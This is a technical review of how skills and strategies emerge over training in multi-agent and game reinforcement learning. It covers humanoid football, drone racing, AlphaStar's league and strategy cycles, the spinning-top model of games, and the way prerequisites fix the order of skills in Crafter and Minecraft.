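| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times | About 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in the test games | Less than 50% | 60% |
| Time when exactly one teammate is within 2 metres of the ball | Falling | More than 85% |

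These measures support one another, and the change in influence is large. The passing test is weaker evidence, because a player that ignored its teammate would still kick to the correct side about half the time.

Liu and colleagues gave no reward for passing or good positioning, and they attribute the teamwork to competitive pressure. The individual phase is easier to explain from the players' training. They received extra rewards for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the goal, and all four drills were for one player, so they began their first match with ball skills but no practice with a teammate. The figure of 1.5 billion steps excludes the drills, which took another 17.5 billion.

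Still, some of the order was probably unavoidable. A player that keeps falling over can't pass reliably, and a teammate gains nothing by running into space if the pass never comes. Capture the flag agents also learned about bases and flags before they learned about their teammate's situation, and in both games a teammate becomes useful only when each player can do something alone.

Liu and colleagues trained three independent populations, with different random starting points but the same movement controller, and all three reached a similar standard. This is better evidence of repeatability than the 30 related agents in capture the flag, although the paper gives one set of dates for the two phases rather than separate dates for each population.

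The researchers also left out parts of the training, again with three populations each time. Without the drills, the players in two populations never learned to run and settled on rolling across the pitch. Those in the third learned to run, but they moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. Without the extra rewards for approaching the ball and moving it towards the goal, players learned to score but could not get up after a fall. The staged training therefore affected which skills the players ended up with, as well as how quickly they learned.

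Liu and colleagues also probed the networks and, as in the chess study, compared the results with probes on the raw input. The raw-input probes could already detect whether a player was on the ground. Probes on the network were better at detecting other facts, such as which teammate was closest to the ball, but worse at detecting whether the teammate had fallen over. Like the capture-the-flag agents, the players had single units that responded to particular situations, including shooting and lying on the ground.

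### Robots and drones

More recent work with robots often follows the same order as humanoid football, training movement first and adding opponents later. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a team strategy on top of existing lower-level skills, and four-legged robots learned to pass, intercept and divide up roles. *RoboStriker* (2026) takes a similar approach to humanoid boxing, where tactics such as slipping a punch and countering appear after the fighters can keep their balance. These results can't show whether balance would have come before tactics without staged training.

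In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two racing drones together, without a separate solo stage. They rewarded the drones mainly for passing gates and finishing laps, with more for whichever was ahead. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block. One drone's speed depended on the competition. It averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent but slowed to 5.3 after the opponent had crashed.

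On the harder track with obstacles, a drone trained with the same rewards but no opponent failed to complete a three-lap run in 50 attempts, whereas a drone trained against an opponent could race there. Competition seems to have helped with basic flying as well as tactics, so the two need not develop in separate stages.

Pasumarti and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, and all three produced strong racers. The two drones took turns in the lead during training. These are phases of a kind, but a reward curve shows only which drone is ahead, not when either learned to block.

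*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) examined behaviour at several points in training, though in battles between small groups of StarCraft units instead of a 3D game. After two million steps, the units had tried various strategies but had never reached their goal. By the end of training, they moved together and concentrated their fire on one target. Coordination again came after more individual behaviour, but without the rewards for chasing that complicate the football result.

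How well agents coordinate can depend on which partners they trained with. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race in groups of up to four. In their main method, the other drones were at first invisible and impossible to hit, so by design each drone learned to fly alone first. For comparison, the researchers trained four drones that always raced with one another. They avoided collisions almost perfectly by settling on different paths around the track. When each drone raced against copies of itself, the average share of the race completed fell to about 60%.

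Those drones had learned to fit in with three particular partners, and a test with the same partners would have made their collision avoidance seem to emerge earlier than it did. The football players trained and were tested with copies of themselves as teammates, so their passing could also depend on familiar partners. The capture-the-flag agents trained with more varied teammates, drawn from the whole population. They also played well alongside people they had never met, and in a survey the human players rated them as more collaborative than other humans.

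## StarCraft II: strategy cycles and league training

In hide-and-seek, each new defence added to the ones before it, but competitive training does not always build on earlier strategies. In a nontransitive game, strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. An agent that cycles through such strategies can keep learning to beat its latest opponent and end up no stronger than when it started. Because each step looks like progress, checking for overall improvement requires comparing strategies from distant points in training.

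DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar is the best-documented attempt to train agents in such a game. The problem is easiest to see in a much smaller game.

### Rock-paper-scissors

The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row against an opponent who chooses the column.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

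Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock and trains only against its latest version. It learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but the agent will keep returning to rock every three rounds of training.

The equilibrium of the game is to play each move a third of the time. Against that mixture, all three moves score zero on average, so no opponent can gain an advantage. An agent can approach it by fictitious play, which means training against the average of all its past strategies. If the agent has so far played rock *r* times, paper *p* times and scissors *s* times, its total scores against that history are

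$$\text{rock}: s-p\qquad \text{paper}: r-s\qquad \text{scissors}: p-r$$

and it plays whichever move scores highest. Suppose that it changes its move when two are equally good. Starting from rock, it plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. After nine rounds it has played rock four times, paper twice and scissors three times. After 900 rounds the counts are 301, 299 and 300.

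Like fictitious play, the agent that trains only against its latest self spends a third of its time on each move. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Fictitious play approaches those shares, but the other agent still divides its time equally. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) notes that the average strategy in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

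Only the average strategy converges, though. Even in fictitious play, the agent's preferred move keeps cycling, so a researcher who looked at individual checkpoints would see it switch repeatedly among rock, paper and scissors.

Whether self-play settles also depends on the learning rule. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) considers players who start with the same strategy and update it in the same way, so they remain identical, as in self-play. It cites a 2024 result by Leme and colleagues that play converges to an equilibrium if the learning rule minimises "swap regret", meaning that the player could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another.

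### Splitting a game into two parts

Most games are neither a pure circle nor a simple ladder. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any two-player game of this kind splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. If φ(*v*, *w*) is agent *v*'s result against agent *w*, positive for a win and negative for a loss, then

$$\varphi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)+c(v,w)$$

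The function *f* gives each agent a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part. The remainder, *c*, is the cyclic part. For each agent, *c* averages zero over all opponents, so an agent that gains from *c* against some opponents loses from it against others. In a finite group of agents, *f* can be each agent's average result against the whole group.

One example is from xiangqi (Chinese chess). *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) took three agents, here called A, B and C, that an AlphaZero-type program produced successively in self-play, and had each pair play at least 100 games. A beat B with a probability of 62%, B beat C with 54%, and C beat A with 63%. (The paper's text names the wrong winner for the last pair, but only this reading produces the cycle it describes.) If these figures are treated as scores, they split as follows, in percentage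 points above or below 50%.

| Pair | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +12 | +2.3 | +9.7 |
| B against C | +4 | −5.7 | +9.7 |
| C against A | +13 | +3.3 | +9.7 |

C has the highest rating of the three and B the lowest, but the cyclic part is larger than any difference in rating. The evidence for the cycle is weak, however. With 100 games, the standard error of a 54% score is about five points, so B may not be better than C, in which case there is no cycle.

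Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this holds in a transitive game. In such a game, self-play also has an advantage over training against one weak opponent, because the agent would soon win nearly every game and have little left to learn from the results.

In a purely cyclic game, the assumption fails completely. An example is the disc game, in which each agent is a point on a disc and beats every point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The best reply to any agent on the edge is a quarter turn clockwise from it, so four successive best replies lead back to the starting point.

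### AlphaStar's starting point

StarCraft II is a war game played in real time. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, technology and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each have their own units. Players see only what is near their own units, so they often have to choose an army before they know what it will face. Balduzzi and colleagues give StarCraft and poker as examples of games in which cycles often arise, because players act at the same time or with incomplete information.

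AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents could build every unit in the game and ranked above 84% of human players.

Vinyals and colleagues used human data because an agent has difficulty discovering new strategies by itself. They explain that an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to carry out thousands of suitable steps by chance before aircraft became useful. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, while one that only imitated people reached 936 and one that combined all the uses of human data reached 1,540.

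Throughout training, agents received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained to imitate humans, and the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following the order of construction in a human game. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence about whether agents learn things in the human order, because it already had the elements of human strategy when this training began. Training could mainly change which of them it preferred and how well it carried them out.

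### The league

AlphaStar's agents trained in a league of agents that were still learning and frozen copies of their earlier versions. Twelve agents of three types trained at the same time for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen copies.

| Type | Number | Opponents | Restarts from the imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all past players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
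| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% of the times it adds a copy |

A main agent tries to beat everyone. A main exploiter looks only for weaknesses in the three current main agents. It joins the league once it beats all of them in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Neither type of exploiter has to be good in general. DeepMind (2019) compares them to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing flaws in their play, without trying to become the best player.

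Main agents played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. To choose past opponents, the league used a weighted form of fictitious play. If an agent beats opponent *B* in a share *x* of games, the probability of meeting *B* is

$$P(B)=\frac{(1-x_B)^k}{\sum_C(1-x_C)^k}$$

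where the sum covers all the candidates and *k* sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose there are three past players, which the agent beats 95%, 70% and 30% of the time. With *k* at 2, it meets them in 0.4%, 15.5% and 84.1% of these games. Plain fictitious play would give each a third, and the agent would waste many games on an opponent it almost always beats.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the experiment, with only Protoss main agents on one map. They rated the agents against a fixed set of opponents and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

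| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest self, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced strong agents quickly, but on average some earlier version beat them slightly more than half the time. This weakness does not show in their rating, which was nearly as high as the mixture's.

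Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter in a later StarCraft II league a specific goal and found that exploiters became much better at spotting weaknesses (*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*).

OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, used a simpler mixture of opponents. According to Li and colleagues, it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, which gives some protection against forgetting. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) mention in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, though the choice of opponents may not have been the reason.

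### What changed during AlphaStar's training

The main agents improved steadily, ranking above 99.5% of human players after 27 days and above 99.8% after 44 days. The improvement seems to have extended beyond familiar opponents, since main exploiters became less successful over time and the main agents did better against separately trained agents that followed particular human strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues also looked for cycles. At each point in training, they calculated the equilibrium of the whole league, the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average. This mixture consisted mostly of recent players, whereas cycling strategies would have kept bringing old ones back. For example, a copy of one main agent, saved on day 20, entered the mixture immediately and dropped out five days later, once newer agents had completely overtaken it.

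They then counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. These raw counts exaggerate the contrast because most possible trios include an exploiter. Judging from how often the league saved copies of main agents, these made up roughly 250 of the 900 players. On that estimate, cycles made up about 2.5% of the trios with an exploiter and 0.01% of those without. So strategies often went in circles among the exploiters but hardly at all among the main agents in the same league.

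Exploiters moved rapidly from one combination of units to another, whereas the main agents changed their armies more gradually. An exploiter that restarts from the imitating network can develop a new speciality each time and doesn't have to stay good at beating anything else.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives a more concrete account of an earlier version, which played only Protoss and trained for 14 days. Early in training, agents in the league favoured risky "cheesy" attacks, such as quick rushes with Photon Cannons (defensive towers, here built near the enemy base) or with Dark Templars, which are invisible to an unprepared opponent. They later abandoned these for other strategies, including building more workers than a base normally needs and sacrificing two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

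A plausible explanation is that rushes win against players who defend badly and fail once most of the league can stop them. A stronger economy then becomes more valuable because games last long enough for players to use the extra resources. DeepMind likens the sequence to the way human players have found new strategies to defeat old favourites since the game's release, but it gives no dates or frequencies for either history. The agents had also learned from the games of people who already knew the later strategies, so the sequence is closer to a change in which known strategies were popular than to independent discovery.

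Evidence about repeatability is also limited. Vinyals and colleagues treat the three races as three independent experiments and report no significant deviation between them. Treating them as independent is reasonable for playing strength but not for the order of strategies, because all three main agents trained in one league and learned from the same exploiters.

### The spinning top

Because some games are full of cycles, the success of self-play in chess and Go is surprising. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the number of cycles depends on the players' skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of styles at that level that can beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle because there are many flawed strategies,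 each with its own weaknesses.

Nash clustering measures the width. It finds the Nash equilibrium of all the strategies, puts those played with nonzero probability in the first cluster, and repeats this with the rest until none remain. Suppose a game has five strategies: an expert that beats all the others, three intermediate strategies that beat one another as in rock paper scissors, and a novice that loses to all the others. The first equilibrium consists of the expert alone. The second plays each intermediate strategy with probability one third, and the novice forms the last cluster. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, so the game is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

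Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this picture and measure the rest. They prove that long cycles exist in any game where the players can exchange enough information through their moves before the result is settled. For the proof, they construct strategies in which each player uses the first part of the game to signal an identity number. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a very long cycle. In Go, this gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

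Nobody would play Go like this, so the proof shows that cycles are possible, but not that an agent will meet them in training. It also doesn't prove that the top is narrow at both ends. The evidence for that comes from samples of players in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, StarCraft II and small versions of Hex and Go. For most of the games, the sample was about 1,000 players created by running search programs at different depths with different seeds, and some of these players tried to lose. The clusters were largest at middling levels of skill in all nine games.

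The samples contain a tiny fraction of the possible strategies, which number more than 10⁵⁶⁷ even in tic-tac-toe, and how a sample is chosen can affect the shape. StarCraft II is the clearest case, because its sample is AlphaStar's league. Czarnecki and colleagues say the result reflects the geometry of the league more than that of the game. The bottom of the shape looks narrow partly because every later agent trained to beat the earliest ones, which could never adapt in return.

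### How many opponents are enough?

The spinning top shape affects which opponents an agent should train against. Suppose that, among the five strategies above, training always produces the weakest one that beats every current opponent. If the only opponent is the latest agent, training gets past the novice and then cycles through the three intermediate strategies forever. Training reaches the expert if the opponents include all three intermediate strategies, because only the expert beats them all.

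Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the population includes a whole cluster, any strategy that beats all its members must come from a higher cluster. In their simulations, small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the best strategy in nearly all the games. Populations of every size kept cycling in the disc game, and a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game.

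This could explain why the programs in this field need such different training methods. An agent that first learns by imitating people starts well above the widest part of the top. Adding tree search to a weak network may have the same effect, which would explain how AlphaZero could train with its latest version as the only opponent. The explanation is hard to test because nobody can directly measure the width of chess or StarCraft II. Czarnecki and colleagues assume that the hypothesis is true when they infer which part of the top each program explored, so the inference is not evidence for it.

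### Human games of chess and xiangqi

Programs may have different weaknesses from people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning top in human games. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess for 2013 to 2020, and also used 2019 games from the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). In every year and on both sites, the largest clusters and the most three-way cycles occurred at ratings between about 1300 and 1700.

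Most players also have ratings in this range, and many complain of being stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues think cycles may be one reason, because players at this level face many styles, and learning to beat one may leave them vulnerable to another. The researchers suggest that players study a wider variety of openings.

The method is not well suited to showing this, because Sanjaya and colleagues treated each narrow band of player ratings as one strategy, rather than grouping players by style of play. A cycle means that band A scored better than even against band B, B against C, and C against A. Neighbouring bands are almost equally strong, so the lower one will sometimes score better by chance and create a cycle.

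The treatment of missing data is more troubling. When two rating bands had played no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result predicted by Elo ratings, and Elo predictions are always transitive. Very high and very low ratings have the fewest players and presumably the most missing pairs, so the method may make the ends of the spinning top look narrow. This would also explain why cycles were most common at the ratings with the most players. Repeating the analysis on simulated players whose results follow Elo perfectly would show how much of the shape comes from the method.

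The xiangqi study by Li and colleagues applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK and again found the most nontransitivity at middle skill levels. It has the same weaknesses, and far fewer games to fill gaps in the data.

Their training experiment is better evidence that cycles matter in board games. They built a program, JiangJun, that trains against opponents drawn from the equilibrium of a population of its past versions. It beat their standard AlphaZero-type program with over 85% probability. Attackers trained specifically to beat each program won 25.5% of their games against the standard program but only 8.4% against JiangJun. Training against varied opponents seems to have made JiangJun harder to exploit, even in a game with no hidden information.

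### Telling a cycle from a step

If the spinning top picture is roughly right, the rise in strength should repeat from run to run, but the order in which agents pick up strategies may not. Many strategies are about equally good at middling levels of skill, so small chance differences can decide which comes first. Agents in one run might learn to rush, then defend, then expand their economy, while agents in another might learn the same three in a different order, or return to rushing after their opponents have forgotten how to stop it. This is still only a prediction, because none of these studies trained several leagues with different seeds and compared the order of their strategies.

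Researchers can tell whether a change was a step or part of a cycle by playing late checkpoints against all the earlier ones. After a series of steps, each checkpoint beats everything before it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the latest version wins every game against its predecessor, loses every game against the version before that, and draws with the one three versions back. Testing each version only against its predecessor would never reveal the cycle. AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule for accepting a new network would have accepted every one of those versions. In ELF OpenGo, comparing only successive versions did miss a decline.

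The test needs about 625 games per pair to distinguish a true win rate of 54% from an even match at two standard errors. Hundreds of checkpoints form tens of thousands of pairs, and some will appear to reverse by chance. Requiring a 70% win rate, as Vinyals and colleagues did when counting cycles, avoids most of these false positives but misses weak cycles.

Past checkpoints also cover only the strategies that training has already produced. An agent can beat all its past checkpoints and still lose to a strategy none of them used, which is why AlphaStar needed exploiters and separate test opponents.

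Match results alone don't show whether an agent has returned to an earlier style. A late agent may go back to rushing but do it well enough to beat the early rushers and every agent in between. Its results would show improvement, although a chart of the units it builds would look like a cycle. To describe the order of strategies, researchers therefore need both the results of games between checkpoints and a record of what each checkpoint does.

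## Crafter and Minecraft: how prerequisites fix the order of skills

An agent learning StarCraft II can try many strategies in almost any order, drop one, and return to it later. Crafting games allow much less of this. The agent plays alone, so no opponent adapts to it, and most of the valuable skills require other skills first. A pickaxe is as useful at the start of training as at the end, but the agent can't make one without a table.

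### The path to a diamond

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent sees its surroundings and inventory as a small image and chooses among 17 actions, such as moving, sleeping, placing a table or making a particular tool. Each episode takes place in a new random world and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 10,000 steps. The agent earns one point the first time it unlocks each of the game's 22 achievements in an episode. It also gains a tenth of a point for each health point it recovers and loses the same amount for each one it loses.

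The hardest achievement on the main path is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. *CrafterDojo* (2025) lists the iron pickaxe as made from one wood, one coal and one iron, near a table and a furnace. The agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and coal. It needs wood and a table to make the wooden pickaxe, and the table also requires wood.

An achievement's depth is the number of achievements on the longest chain that ends with it. Along the main path, wood has depth 1, the table 2, the wooden pickaxe 3, stone 4, the stone pickaxe 5, iron 6, the iron pickaxe 7 and the diamond 8. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also counts eight levels. The other branches are short. In one, an agent collects a sapling, plants it and later eats the grown plant. Drinking, eating a cow, waking up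 after sleeping, and defeating a zombie or a skeleton require no other achievement.

The route to a diamond in Minecraft is similar. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) lists the steps up to the iron pickaxe: logs, planks, a crafting table, sticks, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe. The diamond is the twelfth item.

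### How many orders the rules allow

Crafter's rules allow only three of the 120 conceivable orders for five of its skills: collecting wood, placing a table, making a wooden pickaxe, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. Wood comes first, then the table, and the pickaxe must come before stone. The sword can come at any point after the table. Adding two skills from another branch, collecting a sapling and planting it, raises the number of allowed orders to 63 out of 5,040.

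These counts give a baseline for comparing seeds. If two runs each followed one of the three permitted orders at random, their Kendall's tau would average 0.82. With all seven skills, it would average 0.59. So a tau of 0.8 between seeds would be close to chance for the first set of skills, but informative for all seven.

Crafter's rules allow 37,152 of the roughly 87 billion orderings of the 14 achievements that involve wood, stone, metal and tools. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026), a study of planning in a simplified Crafter, has its agent complete 14 achievements in a fixed sequence and notes that other orders are possible. The Minecraft route is much stricter, and an agent that makes everything itself can get the 12 items in only six orders. It can choose only whether to make sticks before or after the table and when to build the furnace.

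Prerequisites also constrain the measured onsets. An agent can't collect stone without first making a wooden pickaxe in the same episode. At every checkpoint, the success rate for the pickaxe is therefore at least as high as the rate for stone, and it reaches any fixed threshold no later. Agents trained with different seeds must therefore show the same order if they learn to collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and collect stone.

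### Why depth delays a skill

Suppose that a skill takes *k* steps and that an untrained agent completes each step by chance with probability *p*, once it has completed the ones before. The probability of completing the whole chain is

$$P=p^k$$

If *p* were 0.1, the agent would collect wood in one episode out of 10, place a table in one out of 100, and collect a diamond in one out of 100 million. The same formula applies to the chain of rock-paper-scissors rounds that Chen and colleagues used to explain slow learning in hide-and-seek.

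The wait becomes much shorter if the agent learns the early steps first. Once it completes *m* of the steps with a higher probability *q*, the chance becomes

$$P=q^m\,p^{k-m}$$

If *q* is 0.9, each step the agent learns makes a diamond nine times as likely.

| Steps learned | Chance of a diamond per episode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 190 |
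| 7 | 1 in 21 |

If the agent could learn each step from a single success, it would wait an average of 10 episodes for the first step, 11 for the second and 21 for the eighth, or about 120 for all eight. Real agents need many more successes per step, but the waits still add up instead of multiplying. Deeper skills come later because the agent must wait for and learn more steps first.

This works only if the agent has an incentive to learn the early steps. Crafter gives a point for each of them. In the Minecraft task from *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, the agent can earn 140 points in an episode, only 30 of them for the iron pickaxe. If only the diamond earned a reward, nothing would make the first seven steps more likely, and the agent would still face odds of one in 100 million.

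Assuming a constant *p* is too simple for Crafter. An agent choosing actions at random collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4% and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%. So about 18% of the episodes with wood included a table, but only 7% of those with a table included a pickaxe. One likely reason is that placing the table uses up wood, so the agent has to collect more to make the pickaxe.

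### What agents achieved in a million steps

Hafner trained three kinds of agent, Rainbow, PPO and DreamerV2, for a million steps each, with ten seeds per kind. Rainbow estimates the value of each action, PPO is proximal policy optimization, the method used in hide-and-seek, and DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The success rates cover all training episodes, so they reflect both how soon an agent learned a skill and how reliably it used it.

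| Achievement | Depth | Random actions | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 1 | 24.4% | 74.9% | 83.0% | 92.7% |
| Place table | 2 | 4.4% | 52.3% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 59.6% |
| Collect stone | 4 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 42.7% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Collect iron | 6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

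The rates in each column can't rise with depth, but they fall much more at some steps than at others. DreamerV2 collected stone in 72% of the episodes in which it made a wooden pickaxe, but it made a stone pickaxe in only about 0.5% of the episodes in which it collected stone. By the time it had stone, the agent may have run out of wood or moved far from its table. In a longer run of 50 million steps, DreamerV2 learned to make stone tools and occasionally made iron ones.

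Later agents got further in the same million steps. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) used a larger network and better normalisation to raise PPO's score from 8.2% to 15.6%, slightly above the 14.8% of DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3. The score is roughly the geometric mean of the 22 success rates. Adding a training objective that links each situation to the next achievement in the same episode raised the score to 19.0%. Matching achievements across different episodes and giving the agent a memory of its previous achievement raised it to 21.8%. The full agent collected iron in more than 3% of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3, and some runs even found diamonds.

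Moon and colleagues also used a linear probe to predict the next achievement from each network's activations. It was correct 44.9% of the time for ordinary PPO and 73.6% for the new agent. Guessing evenly among the 22 achievements would be correct 4.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common one would do better, and the researchers report no probe on the raw image for comparison. The increase is still good evidence that the additions made the next achievement easier to predict from the activations.

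### Skills that come earlier or later than their depth

Depth is a poor guide to the achievements off the main path.

| Achievement | Depth | Random actions | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 1 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Collect sapling | 1 | 50.2% | 97.4% | 66.7% | 86.6% |
| Place plant | 2 | 44.6% | 94.2% | 65.0% | 84.4% |
| Collect drink | 1 | 9.3% | 24.0% | 30.3% | 80.0% |
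| Eat cow | 1 | 0.4% | 26.1% | 12.0% | 17.1% |
| Defeat zombie | 1 | 0.1% | 39.6% | 2.0% | 53.1% |
| Defeat skeleton | 1 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Eat plant | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Planting a sapling has one more prerequisite step than drinking, but all the agents did it more often. An agent with a sapling needs only one more action to plant it, so even random play often succeeds. Agents wake up by chance so often that we can't meaningfully say when they learn to do it.

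Defeating a skeleton has no formal prerequisite, but skeletons live in caves, shoot from a distance and take several hits to kill. An agent therefore has to explore the mountains and survive there before it gets much practice fighting them. An achievement graph leaves out this kind of soft prerequisite.

Agents learn to eat plants late in training because the reward is delayed. *CrafterDojo* reports that a sapling takes 300 steps to ripen. Moon and colleagues' PPO multiplies future rewards by 0.95 for every step of delay, so when the agent plants a sapling, the point for eating it is worth only 0.0000002. The agent gets an immediate point for planting but has almost no incentive to protect the plant. With DreamerV3's factor of 0.997, the later point is still worth 0.41. Even human experts ate a plant in only 8% of their games, while they found a diamond in 12%.

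An exploration bonus can also bring forward skills that take the agent to new places and delay others that are just as easy. Hafner trained an agent that ignored the game's reward and received a bonus for seeing unfamiliar images. It made a wooden pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes and drank water in 52.1%, both far more often than an agent choosing actions at random. But it planted saplings only about half as often as the random agent, and it woke up from sleep in 7.8% of episodes compared with 93.6%, probably because sleeping shows an agent little that is new.

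### How much the timing varies between seeds

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained DreamerV3 on Minecraft with 40 seeds and 100 million steps per run. They made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses actions partly at random rarely holds down one key long enough to break a block. The first diamond came after 29 million steps. Agents found diamonds in 24 of the 40 runs, and in 50 episodes overall. Since an episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, that is less than 0.05% of all episodes.

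The other 16 runs had not reached even this lenient threshold for onset. Hafner and colleagues report that every run of a revised algorithm found a diamond within 100 million steps, while the other methods they tested got no further than the iron pickaxe. Every run had to obtain items in nearly the same order, but the seeds and algorithms differed in how far they got and how long it took.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later version, Dreamer 4, reached diamonds after learning only from existing recordings of the game. This result is stronger in some ways, but it is weaker evidence about the order of discovery because the recordings already show the order of the steps.

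Runs with different random seeds differ even more in Craftax, a larger version of Crafter with 67 achievements and eight floors below the surface. Gnome warriors live in mines on the second floor down. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided training into 151 sessions and recorded when agents first defeated these warriors in more than 1% of cases. Its three main runs reached this point in sessions 105, 102 and 40. About halfway through training, the first two runs defeated a warrior in 1% of the episodes in which they entered the mines, and the third did so in 69%. By the end, all three did so in 75% to 79%.

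Agents must enter the mines to defeat a warrior, but entering does not guarantee that they will defeat one. Agents trained with ordinary PPO, also with three seeds, entered the mines in 1,668 of 30,720 test episodes and never defeated a warrior. None of the agents in these experiments unlocked any achievements on the deepest floors.

### Recovering the graph from behaviour

An agent's behaviour contains information about the prerequisites it had to satisfy. Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, worked backwards from the order in which agents unlocked achievements. Their method treats achievement *i* as a prerequisite for *j* if

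$$\frac{\text{Before}_{ij}}{\text{Happen}_j}>1-\varepsilon$$

where the top counts the episodes in which *i* came before *j*, the bottom counts all episodes with *j*, and ε allows for a few labelling errors. In Crafter, 11 of the 272 possible links differed from the true graph.

The method can mistake an agent's habits for prerequisites. For example, if an agent always drinks before building a furnace, it would appear to need water for the furnace. To test for this, Zhou and Garg occasionally choose the agent's next target at random so that it tries other orders. The rest of the time, they choose only targets whose prerequisites the agent has already completed in the current episode. Their agent unlocked the four hardest achievements in an average of 49% of episodes and found diamonds in 4%. IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning method, unlocked none of the four after a billion steps.

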